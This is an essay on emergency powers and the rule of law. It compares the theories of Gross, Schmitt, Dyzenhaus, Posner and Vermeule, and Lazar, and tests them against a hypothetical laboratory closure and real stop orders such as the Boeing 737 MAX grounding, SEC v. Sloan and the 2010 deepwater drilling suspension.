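*Secrets and Lies*, an article on intelligence agencies and the rule of law, summarises critics' objection that Gross overestimates how far "skittish publics" can and will control their officials. The example of Jamaica supports their objection. Gross answers that a legislature votes on an indemnity after the danger has passed, when it can think more calmly, and that the vote forces it to take a position it would otherwise avoid. Officials who break the law do not always get approval. General Andrew Jackson ignored a judge's order in New Orleans in 1815 and imprisoned the judge. President Madison would not endorse this, Jackson paid a $1,000 fine himself, and Congress took 29 years to repay him. Gross's last reply is that if people no longer care about liberty, no other arrangement will save it either. That is probably true of a whole society, but it doesn't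 help a minority whose rights the majority is happy to give up.

With a halted technology, the public may err in the other direction and refuse to ratify a halt that was right. If a halt prevents a disaster, people can see the idle plant and the lost jobs but can't identify anyone it saved. Jefferson's rule that people should judge an official by what she knew when she acted would protect her only if voters followed it.

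Secrecy is a more serious problem, because the model depends on the official's confession. Gross records the objection that an official who may break any law for the public good may also break the duty to disclose. Jefferson himself admitted in a private letter, but not publicly, that he had exceeded the Constitution in buying Louisiana in 1803. Even an official with nothing to hide has little reason to confess if her lawyers can stretch a statute to cover what she did. Gross explains well why a democracy should want officials to confess, but he gives few reasons why an official would.

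The missile strikes on Syria in April 2018 show how easily a government can skip admitting a breach of the law. Westbrook (2019), in *Legality and Morality in International Law*, applies Gross's model to the strikes, with other governments in place of the voters. After the United States, Britain and France attacked sites linked to chemical weapons, more than thirty governments expressed political support and twelve called the strikes unlawful. Westbrook argues that the supporters were condoning a justified breach without changing the rule against using force. But Britain maintained that the strikes were lawful, so the approval came without the admission that is supposed to precede it.

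### The people who pay, and the quarrel with Dyzenhaus

When an official breaks the law in an emergency, other people usually bear the harm. McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, argues that Gross assumes a utilitarian ethic, in which a large enough benefit to the majority outweighs a wrong to a few. McCardle also thinks ratification harms victims even when they win in court, because a judgment is a public and final acknowledgement that the state wronged them, and a later vote of thanks to the official undermines it.

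Gross says that ratification need not prevent victims from obtaining compensation, and Little's case supports him. Justice Joseph Story, writing for the Supreme Court in *The Apollon* (1824), accepted that the executive might have to act without legal authority in an emergency, and expected the legislature to indemnify it. But he said that a court could ask only whether someone had broken the law, and must then give the injured party redress. The form of the ratification therefore matters. The judgment stands if the legislature pays the official's damages, but there is no judgment if it bars the lawsuit, as in Jamaica, and McCardle's objection is then very strong. The objection is weaker for most halts, because a company that has lost money cares more about getting it back than about vindication.

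Dyzenhaus objects to the whole idea. According to McCardle, he argues that law constitutes the state, so an official who steps outside the law has no public authority left, and a model that allows such acts creates a legal black hole. Gross agrees that the act has no legal force. He thinks that admitting the breach confirms the rule, much as an apology does, and that judges can interpret rights generously if they know that officials can act outside the law in an extreme case. *Models of extra-legality* (Gross and Ní Aoláin, 2006) also distinguishes the model from political realism, quoting former US secretary of state Dean Acheson, who said that the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 was "not a legal issue". Gross, by contrast, wants the legal issue kept open until somebody has answered for the act.

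Dyzenhaus agrees with Gross that a pretence of legality does more harm than open lawlessness. He finds it less damaging for a judge to say that the president may detain enemy combatants free of legal control than for a court to approve a hearing that gives them no real chance to contest their detention. Unlike Gross, he believes that judges and legislators can avoid both by keeping even an emergency within the law. His argument is the stronger one for foreseeable accidents, because a legislature can write a halt power beforehand. Gross offers his model only for truly extraordinary occasions, and it is most useful where the legislature has failed to write such a power.

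### A minister closes a laboratory

Suppose a private laboratory is altering an influenza virus. On a Friday night two of its staff fall ill, and the health minister learns that an air filter may have failed. No statute lets her close the building, and Parliament does not sit until Tuesday. She orders the company to stop work and lock the doors.

The company may lawfully refuse an illegal order to halt, at least in principle, because an order without legal authority binds nobody. If the minister sends police to seal the building, they are trespassing, and her instructions will not excuse them, just as the president's did not excuse Captain Little. The police therefore also have reason to refuse. An illegal halt works only if other people choose to cooperate, whereas a company must obey a valid stop order first and challenge it later.

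Refusing is still risky for the company, because its lawyers may have overlooked a statute. A court might also accept a defence of necessity, which in Dicey's account covers any citizen who responds appropriately to an immediate threat. In that case the police would have acted lawfully and the company would have been wrong to resist them. If it carries on working and the virus escapes, the people it infects can use the minister's warning as evidence that the company knew of the danger. A prudent company would probably close and protest in writing. If it simply agreed to close, the halt would be informal and the company might lose its claim to damages.

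The minister must also pass Jefferson's test. In many countries a government can ask a judge, even at night, to forbid a dangerous activity. If she had time to do this and didn't, her case fails before the question of ratification arises.

*Disclosure* would mean publishing the order on Saturday morning with a plain statement that no law authorised it. She would set out what she knew about the two illnesses and the filter, and explain why she could not wait until Tuesday. If she cited only her "general responsibility for public health", she would be stretching a legal power to cover the order instead of admitting that she had broken the law, as the model requires. If the method of altering the virus were too dangerous to print, she could show it to a parliamentary committee, although this would fall short of the full disclosure that Gross requires.

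By admitting that she had no authority, the minister would expose herself to *liability*. If the company sued for £3 million in ruined experiments and lost contracts, the dispute would mostly be about the amount, unless the defence of necessity covered her. The company could also ask for an injunction and might reopen before Parliament met. If she defied the court, as Andrew Jackson did, she would commit a second breach that is harder to excuse. Few ministers could pay £3 million, so the lawsuit would threaten her with ruin unless she expected the treasury to pay, in which case the threat would be empty.

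*Ratification* could take several forms. Parliament could pay the damages for her, which would compensate the company and leave the court's finding in place. It could bar the lawsuit, leaving the company to bear the cost of protecting everyone else. It could also, after a public debate, legalise the closure retrospectively and give future ministers a prepared power to close laboratories. Prosecutors might decline to charge her, a jury might acquit her, or she might receive a pardon, but none of these would settle the company's claim. If Parliament does nothing, she owes the damages herself.

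Now suppose the filter was sound and the two employees had ordinary winter flu. Under Jefferson's rule, Parliament should ask what a sensible minister would have believed on Friday night, so it could still ratify the closure. The company would still be entitled to its £3 million. But the test results would be in by Monday, and what the minister had believed on Friday would not justify keeping the doors locked until Tuesday.

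## Whether law can bind an emergency at all

In *Political Theology* (1922), the German jurist Carl Schmitt argued that law cannot govern a true emergency, because law depends on somebody who can decide to suspend it. If he is right, a minister who locks a laboratory in such an emergency may have no law to break. Schmitt wrote the book under the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, and later served the Nazi regime.

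### Schmitt on the exception

Carl Schmitt's *Political Theology* begins, in George Schwab's translation, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt uses "exception" to mean an extreme danger to the existence of the state.

His argument starts from the premise that a legal rule describes a type of situation in advance and attaches a consequence to it. Nobody can anticipate the details of an extreme emergency or list everything that ending it may require, so no rule can settle whether one has begun. Somebody has to decide, and a constitution can at most name that person. If nobody can check the decision, whoever makes it is sovereign.

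Schmitt adds that rules need normal conditions. A speed limit, for example, is useless on a road that an army is shelling. Somebody must first secure order and judge whether it exists, and no rule can do that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Carl Schmitt*, modern constitutions name no sovereign and modern legal theorists have often tried to do without the idea, which Schmitt thought impossible.

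Schmitt knew that constitutions try to contain emergencies with time limits, checks and lists of powers, but he thought these made the question of sovereignty less pressing without removing it. Ackerman's proposal, which requires increasingly large majorities to renew an emergency, illustrates Schmitt's point. Suppose 21 of 100 legislators end an emergency by voting against renewal, but the president announces that the danger is too great and goes on detaining suspects. Somebody then has to decide whether the vote still binds him. Dyzenhaus rejects Schmitt's conclusion but finds the same weakness in Ackerman's scheme. Ackerman would have the courts declare that the president had violated the scheme, although he designed it because he did not trust courts in a crisis.

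Schmitt's main claim does not apply to a regulator's stop order. He says that not every emergency decree or police measure is an exception, because an exception involves unlimited authority and suspends the entire legal order. Grounding an aircraft type suspends only the permission to fly it. But he also saw a smaller version of the problem in everyday law. He thought that whenever the rules do not determine an answer, the official who supplies one makes a decision that law does not control. If he was right, this happens whenever an official has to interpret a vague term in a halt statute.

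### Politics in place of law

Eric Posner of the University of Chicago and Adrian Vermeule of Harvard reach a similar conclusion without a theory of sovereignty. They base their argument on what each institution knows and how fast it can act. The executive has staff and secret reports and can respond within hours. Congress has 535 members, who learn much of what they know about a crisis from the executive. Judges consider a measure only when somebody sues, and they know that a mistaken ruling could allow a disaster. Legislators therefore grant broad powers, judges defer, and the executive does largely what it thinks best.

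The financial collapse of 2008, one of the crises they study, fits this account fairly well. The Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September and passed a revised version four days later. Within two weeks the Treasury announced that it would use some of the money to buy shares in banks, and in December the government agreed to lend some to General Motors and Chrysler.

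Posner and Vermeule (2011), in *The Executive Unbound: After the Madisonian Republic*, conclude that a strong presidency is inevitable in the modern world and that nothing needs to be done about it. They think presidents are still constrained, because a president needs votes, money and the cooperation of officials, and may lose them if people suspect him of exploiting a crisis. He may therefore limit himself to win trust, for instance by appointing opponents, as Franklin Roosevelt did in 1940 when he chose Republicans to run the War and Navy Departments. In a post that Harvard Law School quotes, Vermeule predicts a presidential democracy that does not degenerate into "some sort of Caesarism".

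Their most contested claim, as *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* summarises it, is that law, Congress and the courts do not meaningfully constrain the executive in practice. Mortenson's *Law Matters, Even to the Executive* reviews the book together with one by Jack Goldsmith, a former senior Justice Department lawyer. Goldsmith argues that courts, government lawyers, journalists and inspectors held the presidency to account after 2001 more closely than people usually think.

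Politics and law are also hard to separate. An election restrains a president only if it takes place, and a statute fixes its date. The statute matters even if, as Posner and Vermeule could answer, he obeys it because he fears the public and not a judge. Without it, the public would find it harder to agree that he had gone too far.

Political restraint also depends on people noticing a halt. Passengers notice when a regulator grounds an airliner, but few voters would notice if it mistakenly closed a small laboratory, so the laboratory's owner would need a judge more than an airline would.

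### Legality as reasons that others can contest

On a thin view of the rule of law, a government complies as long as some statute permits what it does. Dyzenhaus calls this rule *by* law and thinks it falls short. In his view, an official has legal authority only if she can justify her decision by principles that protect people from arbitrary treatment, and the people affected must have a real chance to challenge it. He gives judges a large part in securing this but also expects ministers and legislators to help, and he calls this shared effort the rule-of-law project.

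Dyzenhaus's reply to Schmitt concerns cases where the rules give no answer. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a judge in such a case must make new law, much as a legislature would. Dyzenhaus remarks that on Hart's view every such judgement is "a kind of mini state of emergency". He sides instead with Lon Fuller and Ronald Dworkin, American legal philosophers who argued that principles still guide a judge when no precise rule applies. Suppose a regulator halts one firm's machine and leaves a rival's identical machine running. Even if the statute has no rule about rivals, a judge can still demand a reason for the difference and reject a bad one.

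Schmitt may be right that no rule can specify every emergency beforehand, but it does not follow that law cannot bind the person who decides. The law can still require that person to give reasons, respect absolute prohibitions and accept correction. Schmitt could reply that in an extreme case the decider will ignore the correction, but this predicts what the decider will do and does not show that the law set no limits.

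Dyzenhaus accepts that judges often lack the knowledge to test a minister's reasons, and his remedy is to design better institutions. Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, for example, combines expertise in law, immigration and security, and can examine the claim that a foreigner threatens national security. After 2001 it reviewed the cases of foreign suspects whom the government could not deport because they might face torture. Dyzenhaus does not consider it a complete solution, because the statute still let the government hold these suspects without charge for the foreseeable future.

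### Black holes and grey holes

A *legal black hole* is a situation in which no law controls what officials do. The Bush administration tried to create one at Guantánamo Bay by holding prisoners where it claimed American courts had no jurisdiction. In a *grey hole*, some legal controls exist, but they are so weak that the government can do almost as it pleases.

Dyzenhaus illustrates the difference with a British dispute over immigration. In 2004 the government wanted to shield almost all immigration and asylum decisions from the courts. Lord Woolf, the most senior judge in England, publicly condemned the plan, and ministers withdrew it. They replaced it with a review modelled on one that Parliament had introduced in 2002, in which the applicant had five days to apply, a single judge read the papers without a hearing, and no further appeal was possible. Lord Woolf welcomed the change. Another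 judge, who had designed the 2002 procedure, had just dismissed a legal challenge to it. Dyzenhaus thinks the government, with the judges' help, had replaced a black hole with a grey one.

He thinks the grey hole may be worse. A token hearing lets the government claim to respect the rule of law, and judges who accept one in a security case may then accept one elsewhere. He agrees with Gross that pretended legality does more harm than open lawlessness, and writes that even a small amount of legality can be "more lethal to the rule of law" than none.

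This argument is more convincing about a legal system than about the person detained. Even Ackerman's very limited hearing, at which detainees could not contest their detention, would put their names on record so that they could not disappear. A prisoner would reasonably prefer that to nothing. Dyzenhaus admits that it is a delicate matter to say when a grey hole has enough law to count as real protection.

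Vermeule accepts the vocabulary but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009), he argues that the structure of American administrative law produces black and grey holes, and that hoping to eliminate them is "utopian". He concentrates on national security, though some of his examples come from environmental regulation. *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, a reply to Vermeule, explains his view that judges loosen flexible standards such as "good cause" and "reasonableness" in a crisis, leaving only a façade of review.

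The bank rescue of 2008 gives this some support. The Treasury's first draft of the law barred every court from reviewing its decisions. Congress removed that bar and let courts overturn arbitrary decisions, but no court stopped the purchase of bank shares or the loans to the car makers. Dyzenhaus could reply that the lack of court intervention proves little unless the decisions were arbitrary.

Companies can fall into grey holes too. A firm's right to appeal against a thirty-day halt is useless for getting the halt lifted if the only tribunal that can hear the appeal takes three months to sit.

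### Emergencies as a matter of degree

In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), Nomi Lazar argues that both camps wrongly treat normal life and emergency as separate, one with rules and the other without. If the rules vanish in an emergency, politicians can do anything, but if no departure from the rules is ever justified, a government may fail to protect people's lives. She counts Dyzenhaus among the theorists who come too close to the second view.

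She describes the passage from normal life to an emergency as "a shift and not a sea change". Governments limit rights for the sake of order every day, such as when they imprison criminals or inspect restaurant kitchens. An emergency differs in *urgency*, because the threat will not wait for ordinary legislation, and in *scale*, the number of people it may affect. Both are matters of degree. She thinks people recognise emergencies much as doctors diagnose many diseases, from a sufficient number of symptoms rather than one decisive sign.

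So a vague definition of an emergency does not require a sovereign to settle it. People also disagree about what equality means, Lazar points out, but they argue, vote and go to court rather than conclude that one man must decide. She thinks emergency powers should require more caution when a case is less clear. She also favours time limits, because the longer a threat lasts, the more time legislators have had to write a proper law for it.

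Lazar treats an emergency decision as one step in a sequence, whereas Schmitt isolates the moment of decision. In a later chapter in *States of Exception in American History*, edited by Gerstle and Isaac (2020), she argues that protocols, expert advice and earlier rulings shape the decision beforehand, and that courts, inquiries and elections can judge it afterwards. Her example is Kaci Hickox, a nurse whom officials quarantined amid public panic and without scientific grounds when she returned from treating Ebola patients in West Africa in 2014. Hickox went to court and won, and a second lawsuit strengthened the rights of anyone New Jersey might quarantine later.

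Her view fits emergency halts well, since a stop order is more like ordinary licensing than martial law. It is less helpful for deciding where to draw a line. In *The Norms of Crisis Government*, a later chapter of her 2009 book, she writes that emergency powers take on the moral character of the end they serve. Almost every government says its end is public safety, so somebody still has to test whether the measure serves that end.

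### What "imminent hazard" leaves open

American pesticide law lets the Environmental Protection Agency suspend a product at once to prevent an "imminent hazard". The statute says such a hazard exists when continued use of the product during ordinary proceedings to cancel its registration would be likely to cause unreasonable harm to people or the environment.

Suppose a study suggests that a weedkiller causes ten miscarriages a year near sprayed forests, and the agency thinks there is a 60% chance that the study is right. If cancellation takes two years, the expected number of miscarriages during the wait is 12 (10 × 2 × 0.6). If it takes two months, the expected number is one. The definition of an imminent hazard therefore depends on the length of the normal procedure, and the same chemical could meet it if cancellation is slow but not if it is fast. The definition also rules out a suspension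 for harm that would begin only after the proceedings had ended. It does not set the number of miscarriages that is unreasonable when foresters would lose money without the weedkiller.

On Schmitt's account of everyday law, the official who settles that last point makes a pure decision, and the word "unreasonable" hides this. Dyzenhaus thinks the same word obliges her to explain how she weighed the harm against the cost, and a reviewer can reject her explanation if she ignored a flaw in the study or spared a similar product without good reason. Posner and Vermeule would expect a reviewer to accept nearly any explanation while the public was frightened. Vermeule later gave a different answer, and *Legality's Affirmation* (Dyzenhaus, 2017) praised him for showing that the administrative state grew out of the American constitution's own legal logic. On that account, law still governs when its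 wording is vague, because courts have legal reasons for leaving the judgement to the agency.

How far a law limits emergency power can depend on how judges read it. A British wartime regulation let the Home Secretary detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" was of hostile origin or associations. In *Liversidge v. Anderson*, most of the judges in the House of Lords held that his own belief was enough. Lord Atkin dissented, saying that the minister had to show a court his reasons, and the wording allowed either reading. In the 1960s South Africa's highest court adopted the majority's approach when it refused books and writing materials to Albie Sachs, an opponent of apartheid whom the police were holding for interrogation without charge.

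The historian Brian Simpson doubted that Lord Atkin's reading would have helped, because the secret services would have supplied reasons that no judge could check. This is the strongest objection to Dyzenhaus, but it is about secrecy, so it would apply equally to a precisely worded regulation.

The two camps would not accept the same evidence. Posner and Vermeule would look at outcomes, asking whether judges uphold more orders in a crisis than in calm times, whether the wording of the statute makes any difference, and whether an executive that loses in court gets its way by another route. The Interior Department did this in 2010 when it replaced the drilling suspension that a judge had blocked. A run of cases in which governments gave up popular measures because they had lost in court would count against their view. The Hickox case is one example, but a single case cannot refute a claim about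 a tendency.

Dyzenhaus would look at the reasons given. He would note that the Interior Department had to justify its second suspension afresh, and he treats dissents such as Lord Atkin's as proof that the majority could lawfully have decided otherwise. On this method, a long list of timid judgments shows only that judges failed, so the theory is difficult to refute. But evidence could overturn one of his claims, that a legislature can write an emergency statute without creating a legal black hole or grey hole. Schmitt's opposite claim is so sweeping that one statute whose use the courts reviewed properly would disprove it for emergencies of that kind.

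Pesticide law probably comes close to being such a statute. The manufacturer can ask for a prompt hearing, its toxicologists can read the study and attack it, and a court can strike down an arbitrary emergency suspension. If the same two words authorised the halt of a frontier model based on a secret test, they would be no vaguer, but the developer would be in much the same position as the detainee in *Liversidge* unless an independent expert could see and judge the test.

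## Stop orders already written into law, and how they have worked

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX under a power that takes up two sentences of the United States Code. Under *49 U.S.C. § 46105*, as published by FindLaw, the head of the agency, the Administrator, may issue orders at once when he "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety that needs immediate action. He may do so with or without notice and without following the usual federal procedures, but he must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency.

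Anyone who drafts a halt power has to settle the trigger, who decides that it has occurred, how sure that person must be, what the order can reach, how long it lasts, who can review it and what will let the technology run again. The aviation statute gives the FAA Administrator wide discretion on the first three, since his own opinion is the test. Most of the controls apply once he issues an order. According to the official text on GovInfo, he must include his findings of fact in the order, and anyone with a substantial interest has sixty days to petition a federal appeals court. The section contains no expiry clause or restart condition for an emergency order, so the FAA has to supply its own.

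### The 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

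The FAA could have grounded the type then. Instead, on 7 November, it ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. Its analysis found that MCAS, if unchanged, could cause 15 fatal accidents over the fleet's service life, FlightGlobal reported after a House committee released the document. There was still a case for treating the crash as one airline's problem. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that the sensor was a refurbished part with an error of 21 degrees, which nobody caught when it was installed on Lion Air's aircraft. In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety told the committee's leaders that the crash was a "one off" and blamed the pilots. He did not have all the evidence, because Boeing had not told the FAA that one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a 2012 simulator test and found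 the result "catastrophic".

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The next day China's aviation authority told Chinese airlines to stop flying their 737 MAX 8s, nearly a hundred aircraft, because this crash and an earlier one both involved newly delivered planes and happened during take-off. DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019) quotes its conclusion that the crashes "have some degree of similarity". The authority said it would lift the suspension after contacting the FAA and Boeing to make sure that the aircraft was safe.

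Europe followed at 19:00 UTC on 12 March. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own power to respond to an urgent safety problem without full consultation. EASA's *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019) gave the reason that "it cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events". EASA could therefore act without evidence of a common cause, as long as one could not be ruled out.

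About three hours later the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, announced that the agency's review of the data "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" (FAA, 2021). On 13 March investigators obtained new information from the wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off, and the FAA received better satellite tracking of its flight path. Both pointed to similarities with the Lion Air crash, and the FAA grounded the type that afternoon.

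The evidence was probably not the only reason for the grounding. *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (Reints, 2019) reported that President Trump announced it himself. Dozens of countries had already acted, and Boeing told Business Jet Traveler that it had recommended the grounding that day, though it still had "full confidence" in the aircraft.

In the order of 13 March, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), Elwell found only similarities between the crashes that warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". An Administrator could probably have formed that opinion on 11 March from the facts that China cited. The statute allowed an earlier halt, but the FAA delayed because it habitually waited for detailed data.

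Some FAA engineers had wanted to ground the Boeing 737 MAX sooner. One engineer's preliminary estimate put the risk of another crash at more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow, according to an Associated Press report, carried by NBC San Diego, on a later inquiry by the Transportation Department's inspector general. An official said this suggested a 25% chance of an accident within sixty days. Managers never reviewed the estimate because the engineer lacked the detailed flight data to complete it. Meanwhile, FAA officials were frustrated that foreign authorities were grounding the aircraft without data linking the accidents, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*.

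Spread evenly, the estimated 25% chance over sixty days comes to roughly 1.4% over the three days that the FAA waited, and the actual risk was probably lower because many aircraft outside the United States had stopped flying by then. Over the 132 days between the two crashes, the same rate gives about 47%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the engineer had two crashes to count and the fleet had been smaller earlier. Still, the decision in November 2018, when hardly anybody was demanding a halt, probably mattered most.

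The inspector general's first recommendation, according to HSToday, was that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet. The agency had the power to act but no clear written account of how to decide whether to use it. Holmes's rehearsed protocols are meant to fill this kind of gap.

Under the order, aircraft already in the air could fly to their next planned landing but not take off again. Airlines could get permits to fly empty planes to storage or repair, and test flights of a redesigned version could go ahead. An airline that disobeyed risked losing its operating certificate. Emergency orders in aviation can also be partial. In 2025, the Department of Transportation's *Emergency Order establishing operating limitations on the use of navigable airspace* made certain airlines cut a share of their daily domestic flights.

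### Getting an aircraft back into service

The grounding lasted twenty months and had direct costs of about $20 billion. The FAA refused to set a date for ending it. In June 2019 it found another risk that Boeing had to fix, which it might have missed under a deadline. It also decided for itself whether the new design met the rules, a task it often delegates to Boeing's staff. An independent board, including specialists from NASA and the US Air Force, reviewed the work, and the FAA resolved every problem the board wanted fixed before flights resumed.

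In August 2020 the FAA published the proposed restart conditions for comment and received about 230 submissions. Some came from relatives of people killed in the Ethiopian crash, who had fundamental concerns about keeping MCAS. The FAA answered that pilots could fly and land the aircraft safely without the software, so it was acceptable for MCAS to switch itself off after a fault.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) sets out the final conditions. The new software compares two sensors and shuts MCAS down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS can act only once each time the sensors detect a steep angle, and pilots can always counter it with the control column alone. Airlines also had to separate certain wires, test the sensors and test-fly each aircraft.

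Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator. Boeing had designed and marketed the aircraft on the promise that they would not need it. In 2011 it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the old and new versions. A restart condition can force a manufacturer to give up a main selling point of its product.

On 18 November 2020 the FAA lifted the emergency order in stages, according to its *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). For existing American aircraft, the order ended only when the directive took legal effect, so there was no gap in which an unmodified one could lawfully fly. Inspectors would check each newly built aircraft. A foreign aircraft could enter American airspace if its home regulator required the new design or something equally safe. Only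 72 of the 390 aircraft worldwide were on the US register (FAA, *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community*, 2020), and every other country made its own decision.

The emergency order had no expiry date, which Ackerman would distrust in a power to detain people. The check here was that ordinary rule-making, with published reasons and public comment, took over from the emergency power. If the order had expired automatically after, say, ninety days, the aircraft could have returned to service with the original software unless the FAA had acted again.

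The 2013 grounding of the Boeing 787 was shorter and was based on less knowledge. The battery fires that prompted it had killed nobody. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) describes it as the last time the FAA had grounded a new type of aircraft. The agency used an airworthiness directive, its ordinary tool for ordering repairs. Boeing put the batteries in steel cases that vented smoke outside the aircraft, and airlines were flying the 787 again within about three and a half months. Investigators later traced one fire to a short circuit inside a battery cell but did not determine what caused the short circuit.

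The FAA required Boeing to remove the fault that had caused the crashes before the 737 MAX could fly again. For the 787, it accepted a design that would keep the aircraft safe if its original fault recurred. This second kind of restart condition is more useful when a technology fails for reasons that nobody fully understands, but it requires confidence that the failure can be contained.

### Who has to approve

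The FAA can ground a fleet of aircraft on its own authority. Many other regulators cannot halt a technology as easily, and this has more to do with politics than with how dangerous the technology is.

Under the American workplace-safety law passed in 1970, a judge decides whether to order a stop to dangerous work. The Secretary of Labor has to show a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before ordinary enforcement could remove it. An order issued without hearing the employer lasts five days at most. Workers who might be hurt can sue the Secretary for arbitrarily failing to seek an order. In mines, by contrast, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger must order people out of the affected area without asking a judge, and the order holds until an inspector finds that the danger has gone.

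Section 303 of the Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sue to stop pollution that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health, welfare or the environment. If a lawsuit would take too long, the agency may issue an order itself, after consulting state and local authorities and trying to confirm its information. The order lasts sixty days. If the agency sues within that time, the order continues for another fourteen days, or longer if the court allows. In May 2021 the EPA used this power to stop the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, which had showered nearby homes with droplets of oil. It sued in July, just before the sixty days ran out.

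The EU's Seveso Directive requires regulators to issue a stop order once they find a site's safety measures seriously deficient, even if no accident is imminent. The directive is named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. Operators can appeal to a body that national law designates.

Under American railway law, as given in OpenJurist's *49 USC 20104*, an emergency order lapses after thirty days if a company has asked for a review that is still unfinished, unless the Secretary of Transportation decides in writing that the emergency continues. This is a mild check, since the official who gave the order also decides whether to keep it.

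| Law | Trigger | Who orders the halt | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Administrator's opinion that a safety emergency exists | FAA | Until the FAA lifts it |
| US railways | Emergency involving a hazard of death, injury or significant environmental harm | Secretary of Transportation | While the emergency lasts, with a written decision at 30 days if a review is unfinished |
| US workplaces | Danger of death or serious harm before ordinary enforcement can work | A court, at the Secretary of Labor's request | Set by the court, or 5 days if the employer was not heard |
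| Clean Air Act | Imminent and substantial endangerment | A court, or the EPA if suing would be too slow | 60 days for an EPA order, longer if it sues |
| Seveso Directive | Seriously deficient safety measures | National authority, which must act | Set by national law |

Requiring a judge's approval beforehand protects an employer from a mistaken inspector, but the danger continues while lawyers draft the petition. The Clean Air Act's design seems the best of these for a danger that moves fast and may not be what it first appears. The halt begins at once and the agency must then sue, so the company gets a hearing without paying to bring a challenge. Seveso's duty to act is meant for timid regulators, but it may have little effect on them, because an authority that wants to avoid closing a plant can decide that the plant's deficiencies are not quite serious.

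### Ten-day orders for more than a year

A time limit on a stop order does little if the official can keep renewing the order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, could suspend trading in a security without a hearing "for a period not exceeding ten days" if it thought the public interest and the protection of investors required it. The SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin's shares from November 1973 to January 1975, and again from April 1975 to May 1976, by issuing a new ten-day order whenever the last one ran out. The Second Circuit's *Sloan v. Securities and Exchange Commission* gives the dates.

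Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 of the shares, sued the SEC and argued the case himself in the Supreme Court. By then no order was in force, and the SEC said it had no plans for another. The Court still decided the case because a ten-day order always ends before a court can rule on it, and the practice was therefore, in words the Court quoted from the lower court's judgment, "capable of repetition, yet evading review".

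The SEC argued that the ten-day limit applied to each order but did not limit the number of orders. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978). Congress had given the SEC a separate power to suspend trading in a security for up to a year after notice and a hearing, and consecutive ten-day orders would have let it avoid the hearing. The Court added that an agency's claim to need a broad power could not justify going beyond what the statute's language reasonably allowed. It was also unwilling to defer to the SEC's reading, partly because the SEC had never properly explained it.

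The judgment in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Sloan* was unanimous, but the justices disagreed about how far to go. Brennan thought the majority had not conveyed how "flagrantly abusive" the SEC's conduct had been. Blackmun counted 37 suspension orders, all but the last issued without any finding of an emergency. He would have allowed a restrained series of orders in a real emergency, for instance if ten days were too short to warn the public about a suspected manipulation.

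Blackmun was right that some emergencies outlast ten days. The majority left Congress to decide how much longer the SEC could have, and Congress later gave the SEC a separate power to issue emergency orders for the whole market, with its own time limits. The SEC used this power in September 2008 to ban short selling (betting on a fall in price) in about 800 financial stocks. The ban ended after three weeks.

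The holding covers repeated orders "based upon a single set of circumstances", so it does not rule out a second suspension if new facts appear. An agency that loses a case therefore has a strong incentive to find new facts, or at least new reasons, for another suspension.

### The deepwater drilling suspension

The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act lets the US Interior Department suspend offshore operations that threaten serious, irreparable or immediate harm to people, property or the environment. The department used this power on 28 May 2010, five weeks after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed eleven workers and while the well was still leaking. It suspended most drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which idled 33 rigs.

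Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the rigs, and other companies sued. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman issued a preliminary injunction. He accepted that the department could suspend drilling but found that it had not shown how its evidence justified so broad an order. Inspections of the other rigs after the blowout had found few violations. The department's safety report had also implied that outside engineers supported the moratorium, but several of them publicly said they did not.

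The department had a reasonable reply to the point about inspections. Deepwater Horizon had been operating under the existing rules, so a rig that complied with them was not necessarily safe. Nobody yet knew how to stop a blowout at that depth, and the ships that would respond to a second one were busy with the first. The May order might have survived if it had made this argument properly.

On 8 July an appeals court refused to suspend the injunction. Four days later the department withdrew the order and issued a new one with a longer explanation. The new order defined the suspended rigs by their type of blowout preventer (the stack of valves that seals a well) instead of by water depth, but it covered essentially the same rigs. It was due to end on 30 November, but the department lifted it on 12 October, after writing new safety rules for operators.

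Feldman regarded the second order as defiance. In February 2011 he held the department in contempt and made it liable for more than half a million dollars in the companies' legal fees. In November 2012 a divided appeals court reversed him because his injunction had covered only the May order and had not barred the department from issuing a substitute.

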